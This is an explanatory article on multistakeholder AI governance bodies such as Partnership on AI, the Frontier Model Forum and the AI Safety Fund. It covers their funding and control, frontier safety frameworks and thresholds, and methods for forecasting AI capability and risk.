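# Multistakeholder AI Initiatives for Forecasting Risks, Setting Best Practice and Preparing for Harm Before Regulation

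## What these initiatives are and why they come before law

A multistakeholder initiative is a voluntary body or process that involves at least two of four groups (industry, academia, civil society and government) in its work or decisions. In artificial intelligence, such initiatives forecast what the technology will be able to do, record the harm it causes, write guidance for developers, test models, rehearse emergencies and collect promises from companies. They began this work before any law required companies to do it, and few of them can compel anyone to act.

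Multistakeholder initiatives predate their use in AI. MSI Integrity, a human rights organisation that grew out of a Harvard Law School project, traces them to the 1990s, when exposés of sweatshops and deforestation multiplied and governments could not or would not act. Campaigners and companies instead wrote voluntary standards together, and some of the results, such as Fairtrade labels, now appear in supermarkets. MSI Integrity counts an initiative as multistakeholder only if more than one stakeholder group has a place in its main decision-making body. Fransen's stricter definition, which appears in the review *Multistakeholder Initiatives on Sustainability*, requires that business and societal groups both be members and have an equal chance to steer.

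Some of the best-known AI initiatives fail both tests. For the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) took comments from companies, civil society groups and a panel nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations, but the writers kept full discretion over the text. The report meets the looser definition because participation was wide, even though control was not shared. However, that definition blurs the line between a multistakeholder body and a public consultation. The Transnational Institute, in *Multistakeholderism* (2019), points out that there is no agreed definition of a stakeholder, and that in a multistakeholder body proper, unlike a public consultation, businesses and civil society groups make decisions as if they had governmental authority.

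An industry consortium has companies as its members and main funders, though it may consult others. The clearest AI example is the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon and Meta. A government institute is part of the state and spends public money. One example is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, which tests advanced models. A lobbying group exists to influence lawmakers. The line between a lobbying group and a consortium is blurry, since the Frontier Model Forum also responds to US government requests for comment and testified to a House subcommittee in June 2026. Its publications list has 23 issue briefs and technical reports, five public comments and that one testimony, so by a simple count it is mostly a technical body. But a brief on where safety rules should apply can influence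 a law as much as testimony can.

Many bodies called multistakeholder are run by industry in practice. *Rethinking MSIs*, from the Harvard Human Rights Clinic, describes the usual policy-oriented arrangement as led by a corporate body, joined by market-minded officials, friendly civil society organisations and academics. Partnership on AI is harder to classify. Technology companies, civil society organisations and universities set it up as an independent non-profit, but its original multi-year grants came from Apple, Amazon, Meta, Google/DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft. Company funding doesn't prove company control, but it is a good reason to examine the voting rules.

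The political scientists Abbott and Snidal offer a way to sort these bodies, using a triangle with the state, firms and civil society at its corners and seven zones for the possible combinations. U4, an anti-corruption research centre, used it to compare partnerships against bribery, and it applies readily to AI. The Frontier Model Forum sits in the firms' corner and CAISI in the state's. Partnership on AI lies somewhere between firms and civil society, and its exact position depends on how much weight one gives to who funded it.

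### Soft law, and why it arrives first

These bodies write soft law, which Gutierrez, Marchant and Michael (2021) define as substantive expectations that government does not directly enforce. This covers principles, codes, standards and public commitments. A team at Arizona State University found 634 AI soft-law programmes from 2001 to 2019, and according to Tech Monitor about 90% of them dated from 2017 to 2019. By comparison, the EU's AI Act, the first comprehensive AI statute, was still in final negotiations in late 2023, when the World Economic Forum published *Responsible AI governance can be achieved through multistakeholder collaboration*.

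These initiatives come before law partly because they are faster. Marchant's *"Soft Law" Governance of Artificial Intelligence* describes a "pacing problem", in which AI develops faster than any traditional regulatory system can follow. AI also cuts across industries and agencies, and some of its risks, from biased algorithms to catastrophe from a future superintelligence, fall within no existing agency's remit. Soft law avoids both problems because any organisation can start or amend a programme, as *Soft law 2.0*, an essay on the OECD's AI site, explains. Researchers at the Korbel School of the University of Denver observe that government officials join multistakeholder initiatives because they take less time than treaties or regulation.

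Even a legislator who wants to move quickly has to decide what to require while the facts are in dispute. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities grow fast while evidence about their risks comes slowly, so early rules may entrench measures that don't work and late ones may leave people exposed. A voluntary code is less risky under those conditions because the body that wrote it can withdraw it the next year without an act of parliament. The OECD calls the wider approach anticipatory governance, and *How anticipatory governance can lead to AI policies* lists its five elements: guiding values, strategic intelligence (which includes monitoring incidents), stakeholder engagement, agile regulation and international co-operation.

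Developers have incentives to keep important information proprietary, and Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, note that companies often judge their models with internal tests that outsiders cannot check. A government that wants to write a sensible safety rule therefore has to ask the companies it means to regulate. According to unnamed sources cited in 李 (2026), *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, the White House went further in 2026 and told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves first. The sources said it had considered a public-private regulator and drafted an executive order, but put the idea on hold after the heads of Meta and Nvidia objected in public.

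None of this shows that soft law works. It depends on companies already having incentives to act safely, and the companies concede that they may not. Anthropic describes safety as "a collective action problem", in which one firm's caution achieves little if rivals don't match it. MSI Integrity found that almost 40 international standard-setting initiatives existed in human rights by 2010, with little public examination of whether they had protected anyone. Soft law can also delay a statute by taking its place. Some governments have stopped waiting. Australia said on 10 November 2026 that it would legislate mandatory safety frameworks, independent evaluation and incident reports, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). Eight days later, an expert group convened by California's governor recommended that the state, rather than the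 companies, set baseline standards, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026).

### Frontier AI, safety frameworks and capability thresholds

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. General-purpose models are those that can perform a wide variety of tasks. A model that was at the frontier two years ago may now be unremarkable, which makes the term awkward to write into a rule.

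A frontier safety framework is a developer's published set of rules on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. At least 12 companies had published or announced one by November 2025, according to an update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). Most focus on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, on cyberattacks, and on models that act autonomously. People in the field call these rules "if-then commitments". If tests show that a model can do a certain dangerous thing, the company restricts access, tightens its security or delays release.

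The "if" is the capability threshold, a defined level of dangerous ability at which the framework requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI's "High" threshold for cyber risk, for example, covers a model that automates whole cyber operations against reasonably hardened targets. Google DeepMind defines its cyber threshold by the additional harm a model would lead to. Anterola and colleagues show that the same model could therefore cross OpenAI's threshold without crossing Google DeepMind's. Anthropic once listed cyber as a category whose threshold it would set later, but it dropped the category from its framework in February 2026. It still runs cyber evaluations.

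Frameworks also differ in what they contain. In 2025 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compared 12 of them and found capability thresholds in nine, conditions for halting deployment in nine, and conditions for halting development in eight. So a company can have a frontier safety framework that names no threshold and never requires it to stop. Bengio and colleagues also report that there is no established way to validate, before release, a developer's decision that a risk is acceptable.

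### A short history

Partnership on AI dates from 2016, and for its first years the work was mostly about principles. In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risk, gathered researchers at Asilomar in California, where they agreed on 23 principles for AI research, ethics and long-term safety. The leading developers launched the Frontier Model Forum on 26 July 2023. That November the British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where governments commissioned the scientific assessment that Bengio chairs. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments and promised to set thresholds beyond which they would judge a risk intolerable. Summits in Paris (2025) and India (2026) followed. In 2026 discussion turned to self-regulatory organisations, industry-run bodies that write rules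 for their members and can check or punish them. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed one on 14 July, modelled on FINRA, the private body that polices American stockbrokers, according to 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026). The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported that OpenAI confirmed the three companies' work on 15 September. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) added that they hoped to launch the body by early 2027 without government oversight. On 29 September six technology companies signed a one-page White House accord in which they volunteered for audits and third-party evaluation, as Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes. The newest text is the Dumfries House Principles, which King Charles III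 launched on 4 December with executives from six AI companies present. The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) calls the principles industry-backed and not meant to shape a future regulatory system.

### The kinds of initiative

The table groups initiatives by function. It includes some bodies that only partly fit the definition of a multistakeholder initiative, because companies and governments rely on them anyway.

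| Kind | Example | Who takes part | What it produces | What power it has |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting group | Forecasting Research Institute | Researchers, subject experts and skilled forecasters | Probabilities of future capabilities and harms | None beyond persuasion |
| Scientific assessment | *International AI Safety Report* | Over 100 experts, government nominees, company and civil society reviewers | A synthesis of the evidence | None; it makes no policy recommendations |
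| Incident database | OECD AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor | An intergovernmental organisation, for use by all groups | A running record of harms and hazards | Cannot oblige a company to report |
| Best-practice forum | Partnership on AI | Companies, civil society groups, academic institutions | Guidance, for example on releasing large models safely | Partners choose whether to follow it |
| Testing and audit body | METR | Non-profit researchers, and developers who grant access | Evaluations of models and of companies' safety policies | Needs the developer's consent to see an unreleased model |
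| Emergency exercise | The 2024 AI tabletop exercise of CISA, the US cybersecurity agency | Government agencies and technology companies | Lessons for a shared response plan | None; participation is voluntary |
| Commitment | Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments | Companies, with governments as hosts | Promises to publish frameworks and thresholds | Reputation, unless a legislature adopts the promise |
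| Self-regulator | Standards Authority for Frontier AI (a plan as of September 2026) | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic | Planned standards for testing, incident reports and auditors | Undecided |

As the right-hand column shows, these bodies have almost no power to enforce anything. What influence they have comes mostly from using one another's work, as when a forecast gives a developer a reason to set a threshold, which then gives testers something to test for.

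### The running example: help with biological weapons

The chain is clearest for the risk that an AI system might help someone make a biological weapon. Bengio and colleagues report that general-purpose models can supply details about pathogens and expert-level laboratory instructions. They add that nobody yet knows how much material obstacles, such as obtaining equipment and samples, still hold a novice back.

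Forecasters estimate how much more likely a man-made epidemic becomes if a model can coach a beginner through the laboratory work. Developers set a capability threshold based on that risk, and in May 2025 the Frontier Model Forum published a brief on biosafety thresholds for frontier AI. Testers then evaluate each new model. In 2025, several companies could not rule out that their models would meaningfully help novices, so they released them with additional safeguards. Legislators write the concern into law. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, as Anterola and colleagues summarise them, require developers to mitigate risks of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage.

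Events did not follow that order so neatly. The Frontier Model Forum published its taxonomy of biological safety tests in December 2024, five months before its brief on the thresholds that such tests are supposed to inform. And the step from forecast to threshold is weaker than it looks. Anterola and colleagues tried to derive common thresholds from expected harm, which for each route of attack *j* is

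$$E[H_j] = N_j \times P_{\text{success},j} \times h_j$$

where *N* is the number of attempts in a year, *P* the chance that an attempt succeeds and *h* the harm from a success. The contribution of AI is the expected harm with the model minus the expected harm without it, summed over all the routes. For cybercrime one can at least begin to fill this in: the FBI logged 859,532 complaints and $16.6 billion in reported losses in 2024, and one recent estimate puts the worldwide damage at about $500 billion a year, give or take a great deal (the 90% interval runs from $100 billion to $1 trillion). Even there, the success rates and the effect of different release conditions are the researchers' own illustrative guesses.

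For biological weapons, they found too little evidence to support any numerical estimate. The companies that added safeguards in 2025 therefore did so because they could not rule out the danger, without having measured its size. That is a defensible way to treat a possible epidemic, but it leaves each company to decide how much doubt is enough to justify safeguards.

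## Who belongs, who pays and who decides

Companies can take such questions to a shared body. Its recommendations will depend on who its members are, who pays for it and who has to agree before it publishes. The founders of Partnership on AI, the Frontier Model Forum and MLCommons made different choices on all three.

### Partnership on AI

Partnership on AI is a charity under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code. Its *Annual Report 2025* lists about 140 members, called partners. The list includes Apple, Google, Meta, OpenAI, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), UNICEF, the Associated Press and South Korea's AI Safety Institute, but not Anthropic.

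The charity Partnership on AI took in $9,023,889 in 2024 and spent $8,372,133, according to ProPublica's *Partnership On Ai To Benefit People And Society*. Gifts made up 92.8% of the income. The year before, it ran a deficit of about $1.5 million. In its report on 2025, Partnership on AI says 53% of its revenue came from companies and 47% from philanthropy.

That split doesn't show how much of the money comes from a few large donors. Partnership on AI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2026) reports $33.3 million in gifts from 2020 to 2024. US charities have to calculate how much of their support comes from large donors, and the return does this by counting each donor's gifts only up to 2% of total support, or about $700,000 over the five years. Governments and publicly supported charities are exempt from the limit. Gifts above the limit came to $15.0 million. Donors who each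 gave more than $700,000 therefore supplied more than 45% of the money, since the $15.0 million excludes the first $700,000 from each of them. The public version of the return leaves out the donors' names, but some of them are probably foundations.

Partnership on AI's *Transparency and Governance* describes the charity's rules meant to stop this money from buying conclusions. Companies' main gifts must go to the organisation as a whole, not to a particular project. The bylaws require equal numbers of directors from companies and from non-profits. Directors approve the overall strategy and every new partner, but they don't decide what a project finds. In effect, staff have the final say over a publication and no partner has a veto, at least on paper.

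The board has kept to the equal-seats rule. Partnership on AI's *Our Team*, a roster that predates changes made in August 2025, lists nine directors from companies and nine from universities, foundations, non-profits and the BBC. One director came from the Ford Foundation, a founding partner of Humanity AI, the philanthropic coalition that gave Partnership on AI a $500,000 grant. Partnership on AI announced that the chair passed in March 2026 from Apple's Jerremy Holland to Jatin Aythora of the BBC, with vice-chairs from Capital One and the non-profit sector. Neither Aythora nor either vice-chair works for a frontier developer.

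### The Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum describes itself as an "industry-supported non-profit". Its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* sets out three tests for membership. A firm must show that it has the expertise and resources to develop frontier models or deploy them at scale, have a track record of safety, and clearly intend to contribute. The resource requirement excludes almost everyone, including universities and trade unions, however much they know about AI.

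Each of the Forum's six directors works for a different member company. Most have policy jobs, such as head of global affairs at Anthropic or head of national security policy at OpenAI. Five of the six companies also had someone on Partnership on AI's board in the older roster, and Natasha Crampton of Microsoft sat on both boards. The Forum's revenue was $2 million in fiscal 2024 and $3 million in fiscal 2025. The 2025 figure averages no more than $500,000 per company, which is very little for companies of their size.

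The Forum's three mandates are to identify best practice and support standards, advance the science of AI safety and security, and help government, academia, civil society and industry share information. So far only member firms have signed its information-sharing agreement.

The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) does not state in its annual report who approves its publications, but its descriptions of the work suggest that members have to agree. Outside experts joined the working group on biological risk and could argue their views there. But the Forum presents its biosafety thresholds as an emerging industry consensus, which would be hard to do if one of six companies rejected a threshold. The Forum says another brief, on which biological safety test results should be public, reflects "preliminary thinking across FMF member firms", so the companies being tested were proposing how much the public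 should learn about the tests.

### The AI Safety Fund

The Forum also runs a research fund, and control of it has moved without any change to its stated purpose. Leading developers and philanthropists set up the $12 million AI Safety Fund in late 2023 to pay for independent safety research. The money came from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and from philanthropic donors Schmidt Sciences, the Packard and McGovern foundations, and investor Jaan Tallinn.

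At first the Meridian Institute, a separate non-profit, ran the fund. The first round gave $4 million to 12 recipients for work on biosafety tests, dangerous capabilities and deceptive behaviour by AI systems. In June 2025 the institute announced that it was closing, and the Frontier Model Forum took over. That November the Forum awarded more than $5.2 million to 11 recipients. The two rounds add up to about $9.2 million, although the Forum's executive director has given a figure of more than $10 million. If the lower figure is right, less than $3 million remains, which the Forum says it will spend on narrow projects.

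Two of the grants concern the biological risks described earlier. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, built the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions with original photographs and microscope images that measures whether a model can help someone fix problems in virus research. Nemesys Insights wrote about 1,000 prompts to test what help models will give with bacterial weapons, and is withholding them until reviewers decide whether publishing them would be dangerous.

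When the Meridian Institute closed, the fund lost the only organisation that separated the companies from decisions about awards. Four of the companies whose models the grantees test now help govern the body that picks the grantees. Nothing suggests that they have misused this position, and regulators and academics can run the virology test on the donors' own models. Still, researchers who hope for another grant have a reason to soften their criticism of these companies.

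### MLCommons

MLCommons is an engineering consortium that builds benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing systems. Its best-known benchmark, MLPerf, measures how fast computers train and run AI models, while AILuminate measures how often a chatbot gives hazardous answers. Companies dominated the board when MLCommons launched in December 2020, with members from Alibaba, Facebook, Google, Intel and Nvidia and one Harvard professor. The technical work happens in open working groups, where academics can debate definitions with company engineers. MLCommons joined Partnership on AI in April 2026.

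Companies that enter MLPerf check one another's results before publication. A chipmaker would like the test to favor its chips, but its rivals want to catch it cheating. This kind of checking works much less well for safety. Developers compete on safety scores too, but they all gain from an easier test, even if the whole industry passes it.

### The capture argument

Critics of these bodies worry about capture, in which companies come to control an organisation meant to restrain them. This can happen without corruption. Funders choose the subjects, any proposal that would burden a member heavily fails because members must agree, and civil society groups eventually leave because nobody pays for their staff time.

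Some evidence suggests that funders choose the subjects. The Forum has workstreams on biology, cyber risk, the security of AI systems and safety frameworks, but none on jobs, discrimination or children. Partnership on AI, which has civil society on its board, published work in 2025 on AI's effects on workers and on how to involve the people AI affects. Part of this difference is a sensible division of labour, since the Forum exists to deal with severe risks. But both bodies depend heavily on company money, so board seats seem to matter more than the source of funds, though two cases are too few to be sure.

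Unearmarked gifts don't remove the funders' influence either. A company that can't direct its gift to a project can still decline to give next year, and that possibility matters to a charity that recently ran a $1.5 million deficit.

The best evidence on consensus comes from Access Now, a digital rights organisation that resigned from Partnership on AI in October 2020 after about a year as a member. On joining, it had written in *Artificial intelligence we just became a member of the Partnership on AI* that ethical principles were only a first step and that binding safeguards had to follow. In its resignation letter, Access Now complained of "an increasingly smaller role for civil society" and wrote that it had not found that the partnership changed member companies' attitudes or encouraged them to consult civil society systematically. Members disagreed so much that the resulting publications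 were of little use to Access Now. It wanted human rights impact assessments, red lines and an outright ban on technologies that enable mass surveillance, such as facial recognition, and it concluded that the partnership's output could not be reconciled with those positions.

Access Now's departure supports the claim that consensus removes demanding proposals, but it is weaker evidence for the rest of the argument. Access Now wanted to spend its effort on governments that were open to bans, which was a reasonable choice. It did not accuse any funder of interfering or cite lack of pay as a reason for leaving. Civil society groups also did not leave en masse. The ACLU, which has also campaigned against facial recognition, is still a partner and had a director on the board in the older roster. A group can value membership even if it knows it won't get a ban that way.

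Capturing a voluntary body may not be worth a company's trouble, because people who want to prevent regulation have more direct methods. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) describes a political fund that started with more than $100 million from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway and OpenAI's Greg Brockman to discourage AI regulation. That is over 30 times the Forum's annual revenue. The fund reported no new donations in its latest quarter, and its pro-safety rivals were gaining. But its size suggests that steering a guideline is a minor part of how the industry influences policy, and that critics who look only at the voluntary bodies will miss most of that influence.

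### What developers bring

Defenders of company membership reply that a body without developers would lack essential information, because developers hold the unreleased models, the test results and the records of misuse. The Partnership on AI's analysis of its framework for synthetic media (images, audio and video made or altered by AI) drew on case studies from 18 organisations that support the framework, including Google. An outside critic would have struggled to get Google to explain in writing how it had applied the guidance.

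The Pro-Human AI Coalition shows what an initiative can do without the largest developers. More than 50 organisations launched it on 15 September 2026, according to Project Liberty's *50+ Leading Organizations Launch Coalition for Pro-Human AI* (2026). Its founders argue that a handful of corporations are deciding how AI works without any challenge to their profits, and they can say this plainly because the coalition doesn't need those corporations to agree. Its programme consists mostly of co-ordinating policy, testing campaign messages and encouraging demand for better products, none of which requires access to unreleased models. One of its co-founders comes from the Future of Life Institute, which is also a partner of Partnership on AI, so at least one organisation works through both bodies.

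The reply is right that developers have to supply the information, but that doesn't mean they have to fund the body, fill its board or choose its grantees. The AI Safety Fund worked for its first round with developers' money and somebody else in charge. The harder problem is that a developer with no control may decide not to share anything, and a voluntary body can't make it share.

### The companies that use AI

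On 19 November 2026, FedEx, GE Aerospace, General Motors, JPMorgan Chase, Pfizer, John Deere and United Airlines launched America's AI Deployer Council (Mills, 2026, *Corporate America demands a stronger voice on AI*). A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system in its own work, while a developer builds the system. The seven companies complained that developers had too large a share of the conversation on AI policy, and they wrote in an open letter that corporate America had "so far been left out of the conversation".

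John Bailey, an adviser to the council, told Mills that AI companies have to report incidents to regulators but not to the businesses that use their models, even though those businesses manage the risk at their end. He also worried that if a developer or the government used a "kill switch" to shut down a model abruptly after an incident, companies that had built it into critical systems could face new dangers.

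The complaint about Washington looks fair. *Trump, top tech firms sign accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) names executives at the September White House meeting only from firms that build AI or supply its infrastructure. The complaint applies less well to voluntary bodies. JPMorgan Chase, for example, is a partner of Partnership on AI, which has a steering committee for companies that use AI. The new council is also an industry consortium with no seats for workers or customers, and one of its aims is to make a stronger public case for AI's benefits. Better incident reports would benefit everyone, including the council's members. But the members' interest in keeping a model running after an incident can conflict with public safety, because in some emergencies turning it off will be safest.

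### Judging any such body

Organisers often announce an initiative before settling how it will work. When the Gates Foundation gathered 60 partners, including Anthropic and Google, to improve AI in under-represented languages, its chief executive said that governance and other details were still under discussion, according to Associated Press' *Gates Foundation launches coalition to build more representative language data sets*. Five questions are worth asking at that stage and again a few years later.

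1. What share of the money comes from the companies that the body's advice would constrain, and how much from the largest few donors? For a US public charity, the support calculation in its tax return gives a rough answer to the second part.
2. Who can stop a publication? A body with no formal veto may still have one in practice if it publishes only what every member accepts.
3. Does the body publish disagreement? Readers learned how far Access Now differed from Partnership on AI because Access Now published its own letter on the way out.
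4. What evidence can the body see? Case studies that companies write about themselves are useful, but they aren't the same as access to models, test results and incident records.
5. Can the body expel a member, and has it ever done so? The Forum requires a track record of safety from firms that join. That requirement means little unless a firm can lose its place by losing the record, and competition law may make rivals cautious about throwing one another out.

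## Forecasting how capable and how dangerous AI will become

Forecasters need less from developers than most voluntary bodies do, because they can work from published test scores and news reports even if a company refuses to share its data. Much of the forecasting on AI risk comes from the Forecasting Research Institute. Its chief scientist, the psychologist Philip Tetlock, is known for studying "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting events such as elections and wars. The institute asks superforecasters and specialists to put probabilities on what AI will be able to do and how much harm will follow. A developer that sets a capability threshold already has some belief about how likely harm is, and stating that belief as a forecast lets other people check it.

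### From a question to a score

A forecasting exercise begins with a question and a resolution rule, which names the date, the data source and the result that will count as a yes. This is easy for everyday matters, such as whether Wikipedia will still list the swimmer Summer McIntosh as the world record holder in the 400-metre individual medley on a certain day, an example from the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* Questions about AI policy are harder to define. In the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models.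 The question stayed open because the rule covered only a first release, and Anthropic had already released both models. The 50% is therefore not the chance that a government will intervene at all, since one already has.

The Forecasting Research Institute then recruits both subject experts and skilled forecasters, since someone who knows virology may have no practice at estimating probabilities and a good forecaster may know no virology. For the study summarised in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, it recruited faculty from leading molecular biology laboratories, people who had attended workshops on AI and biosecurity, and generalists who had done well in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. Recruitment can bias the result, since people who go to workshops on AI and biosecurity probably worry about the subject more than the average virologist does. *Artificial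 General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, lists this selection bias among the weaknesses of expert surveys, along with framing effects, where the wording of a question shifts the answer, and anchoring, where people stay close to the first number they saw.

Each participant gives a probability and writes down the reasons for it, which lets readers see whether two people who both said 5% agreed on why. In some exercises the participants then see one another's answers and revise their own. The Delphi method does this anonymously over several rounds, which makes it harder for people to defer to the most senior person present. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1.7 million words of written reasons from the institute's standing panel of experts. It found that about half of the variation in the panel's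 forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and about half from each expert's own uncertainty.

Next, the organisers pool the answers. Suppose three people put the chance of some harm at 1%, 5% and 20%. The median, or middle answer, is 5%. The mean is 8.7%. Another method is the geometric mean of odds, which turns each probability into odds, multiplies them, takes the *n*th root and converts the result back into a probability:

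$$o=\left(\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}\right)^{1/n},\qquad p=\frac{o}{1+o}$$

Here the odds are 0.0101, 0.0526 and 0.25, their geometric mean is 0.0510, and the pooled probability is 4.9%.

These methods can give different results when one person gives an extreme answer. If the lowest forecaster says 0.01% instead of 1%, the mean falls only to 8.3% and the median stays at 5%, but the geometric mean of odds falls to 1.1%. If the highest forecaster says 60% instead of 20%, the median again stays at 5%, while the mean rises to 22% and the geometric mean of odds to 8.5%. The Forecasting Research Institute mostly reports medians, so its headline figures stay the same however high a worried minority's estimates are. This is useful for ordinary questions, because one eccentric forecast can't distort the result, but it is less obviously right for catastrophes. If you think each of the three forecasters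 is equally likely to be the one who understands the problem, your probability should be the mean.

Once the answer is in, the organisers can score the forecasts. The usual measure is the Brier score, named after one of the meteorologists who, as Witkowski (2021) recounts, worked out in the 1950s how to reward honest predictions:

$$BS=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-y_i)^2$$

Here *p* is the forecast and *y* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25. The Brier score is a "proper" scoring rule, which means that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they actually believe. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives an example of a rule that isn't proper, which awards points equal to the probability a forecaster gave to the correct outcome. Under that rule, someone who believes an event is 80% likely expects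 0.68 points if they report 80% and 0.80 if they report 100%, so they do better by exaggerating. Under the Brier score, the same person expects a penalty of 0.16 for reporting 80% and 0.20 for reporting 100%.

Forecasts about 2100 can't be scored against real outcomes for decades. One workaround is to reward people for predicting what other forecasters will say. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned some people to this method and others to an ordinary scoring rule based on real outcomes. The two groups were equally accurate, and both did better than a control group. But the researchers could measure accuracy only on questions that had answers, so the experiment can't establish how well the method works for events decades away.

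Predictions about other people's opinions are also easy to misread, because the share of a panel expected to report an event can differ from the event's probability. A forecaster might think there is a 25% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030, that 90% of a panel would recognise it if it came, and that 10% would claim to see it even if it hadn't. The forecaster should then expect 30% of the panel, on average, to report rapid progress. When the Forecasting Research Institute launched its panel, critics objected that it had presented an expected share of panellists as a probability in one result, and the institute reworded the report and the launch post, *Introducing LEAP*.

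### The 2022 tournament and its first results

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 169 participants. About half were superforecasters and half were specialists in AI, nuclear weapons, climate or pandemics. The tournament had four stages, with incentives for accurate forecasts and for written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. If good arguments lead people to agree, the participants' forecasts should have converged.

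Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that specialists were more pessimistic than superforecasters, most of all about AI, and that four months of discussion moved neither side by much. The tournament's design may partly explain this. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part and whose account appears in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning and thought that the persuasion was "spread too thinly over 59 questions". So the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with 22 people who disagreed about AI, asking them to look for questions, resolvable by 2030, whose answers would most change their minds. The institute reports that the worried participants, all of them specialists, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%,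 while the sceptics, mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%.

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, including four about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reported how the participants had done. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
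|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (multiple-choice questions across academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

On the olympiad question, a forecast of 2.3% gets a Brier score of 0.95 and one of 8.6% gets 0.84, both far worse than the 0.25 for a 50% forecast. One miss is weak evidence of poor calibration, since events that a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 2.3% chance should happen about once in 43 times. Four misses in the same direction are stronger evidence, though the four questions are not independent, because the same improvement in language models drove all four outcomes.

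The forecasters were too optimistic about climate technology. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 per kilogram and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. They also expected machines to capture at least thirty times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines did. Their errors about AI were therefore probably specific to AI, rather than the result of a general tendency to expect little change.

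Experts and superforecasters scored almost identically, and both did far better than a sample of the educated public. But individual forecasters did not beat the simple methods of assuming no change or extending the current trend. Taking the median of the participants' answers improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. These pooled forecasts may have been slightly better than assuming no change, but they still didn't beat extending the trend. A civil servant who wants to know next year's benchmark scores could therefore do about as well by extending the trend as by convening a tournament. The case for a tournament has to rest on questions that have no trend to extend, such as whether a new capability will lead to harm.

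### The expert panel

The institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, a three-year series of monthly surveys of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, people in industry, superforecasters and members of the public. Because LEAP returns to the same people, it can show whether individuals have changed their minds. Ordinary surveys can't, because their respondents differ each time. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* illustrates the problem with the median date that AI researchers gave for artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do whatever human workers can), which moved from 2061 in a survey published in 2018 to 2047 in a 2023 survey. The shift could reflect evidence or an old habit of placing AGI 15 to 25 years in the future.

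LEAP defines AGI strictly, as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A majority of panellists must also agree that such a system exists. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in spring 2026 the median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100 and, if it did, a median year of 2050. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median year of 2047.

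The experts' answers imply about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, because they gave AGI an 80% chance of ever being developed and, if it was, a 50% chance of arriving by then. On the same condition, they gave it a 75% chance of arriving before 2065, and a straight line between the two dates puts the overall even chance at around 2057. These figures are rough, since the median answers to two questions need not come from the same person, but the panel's forecast is still weaker than "experts expect AGI by 2050".

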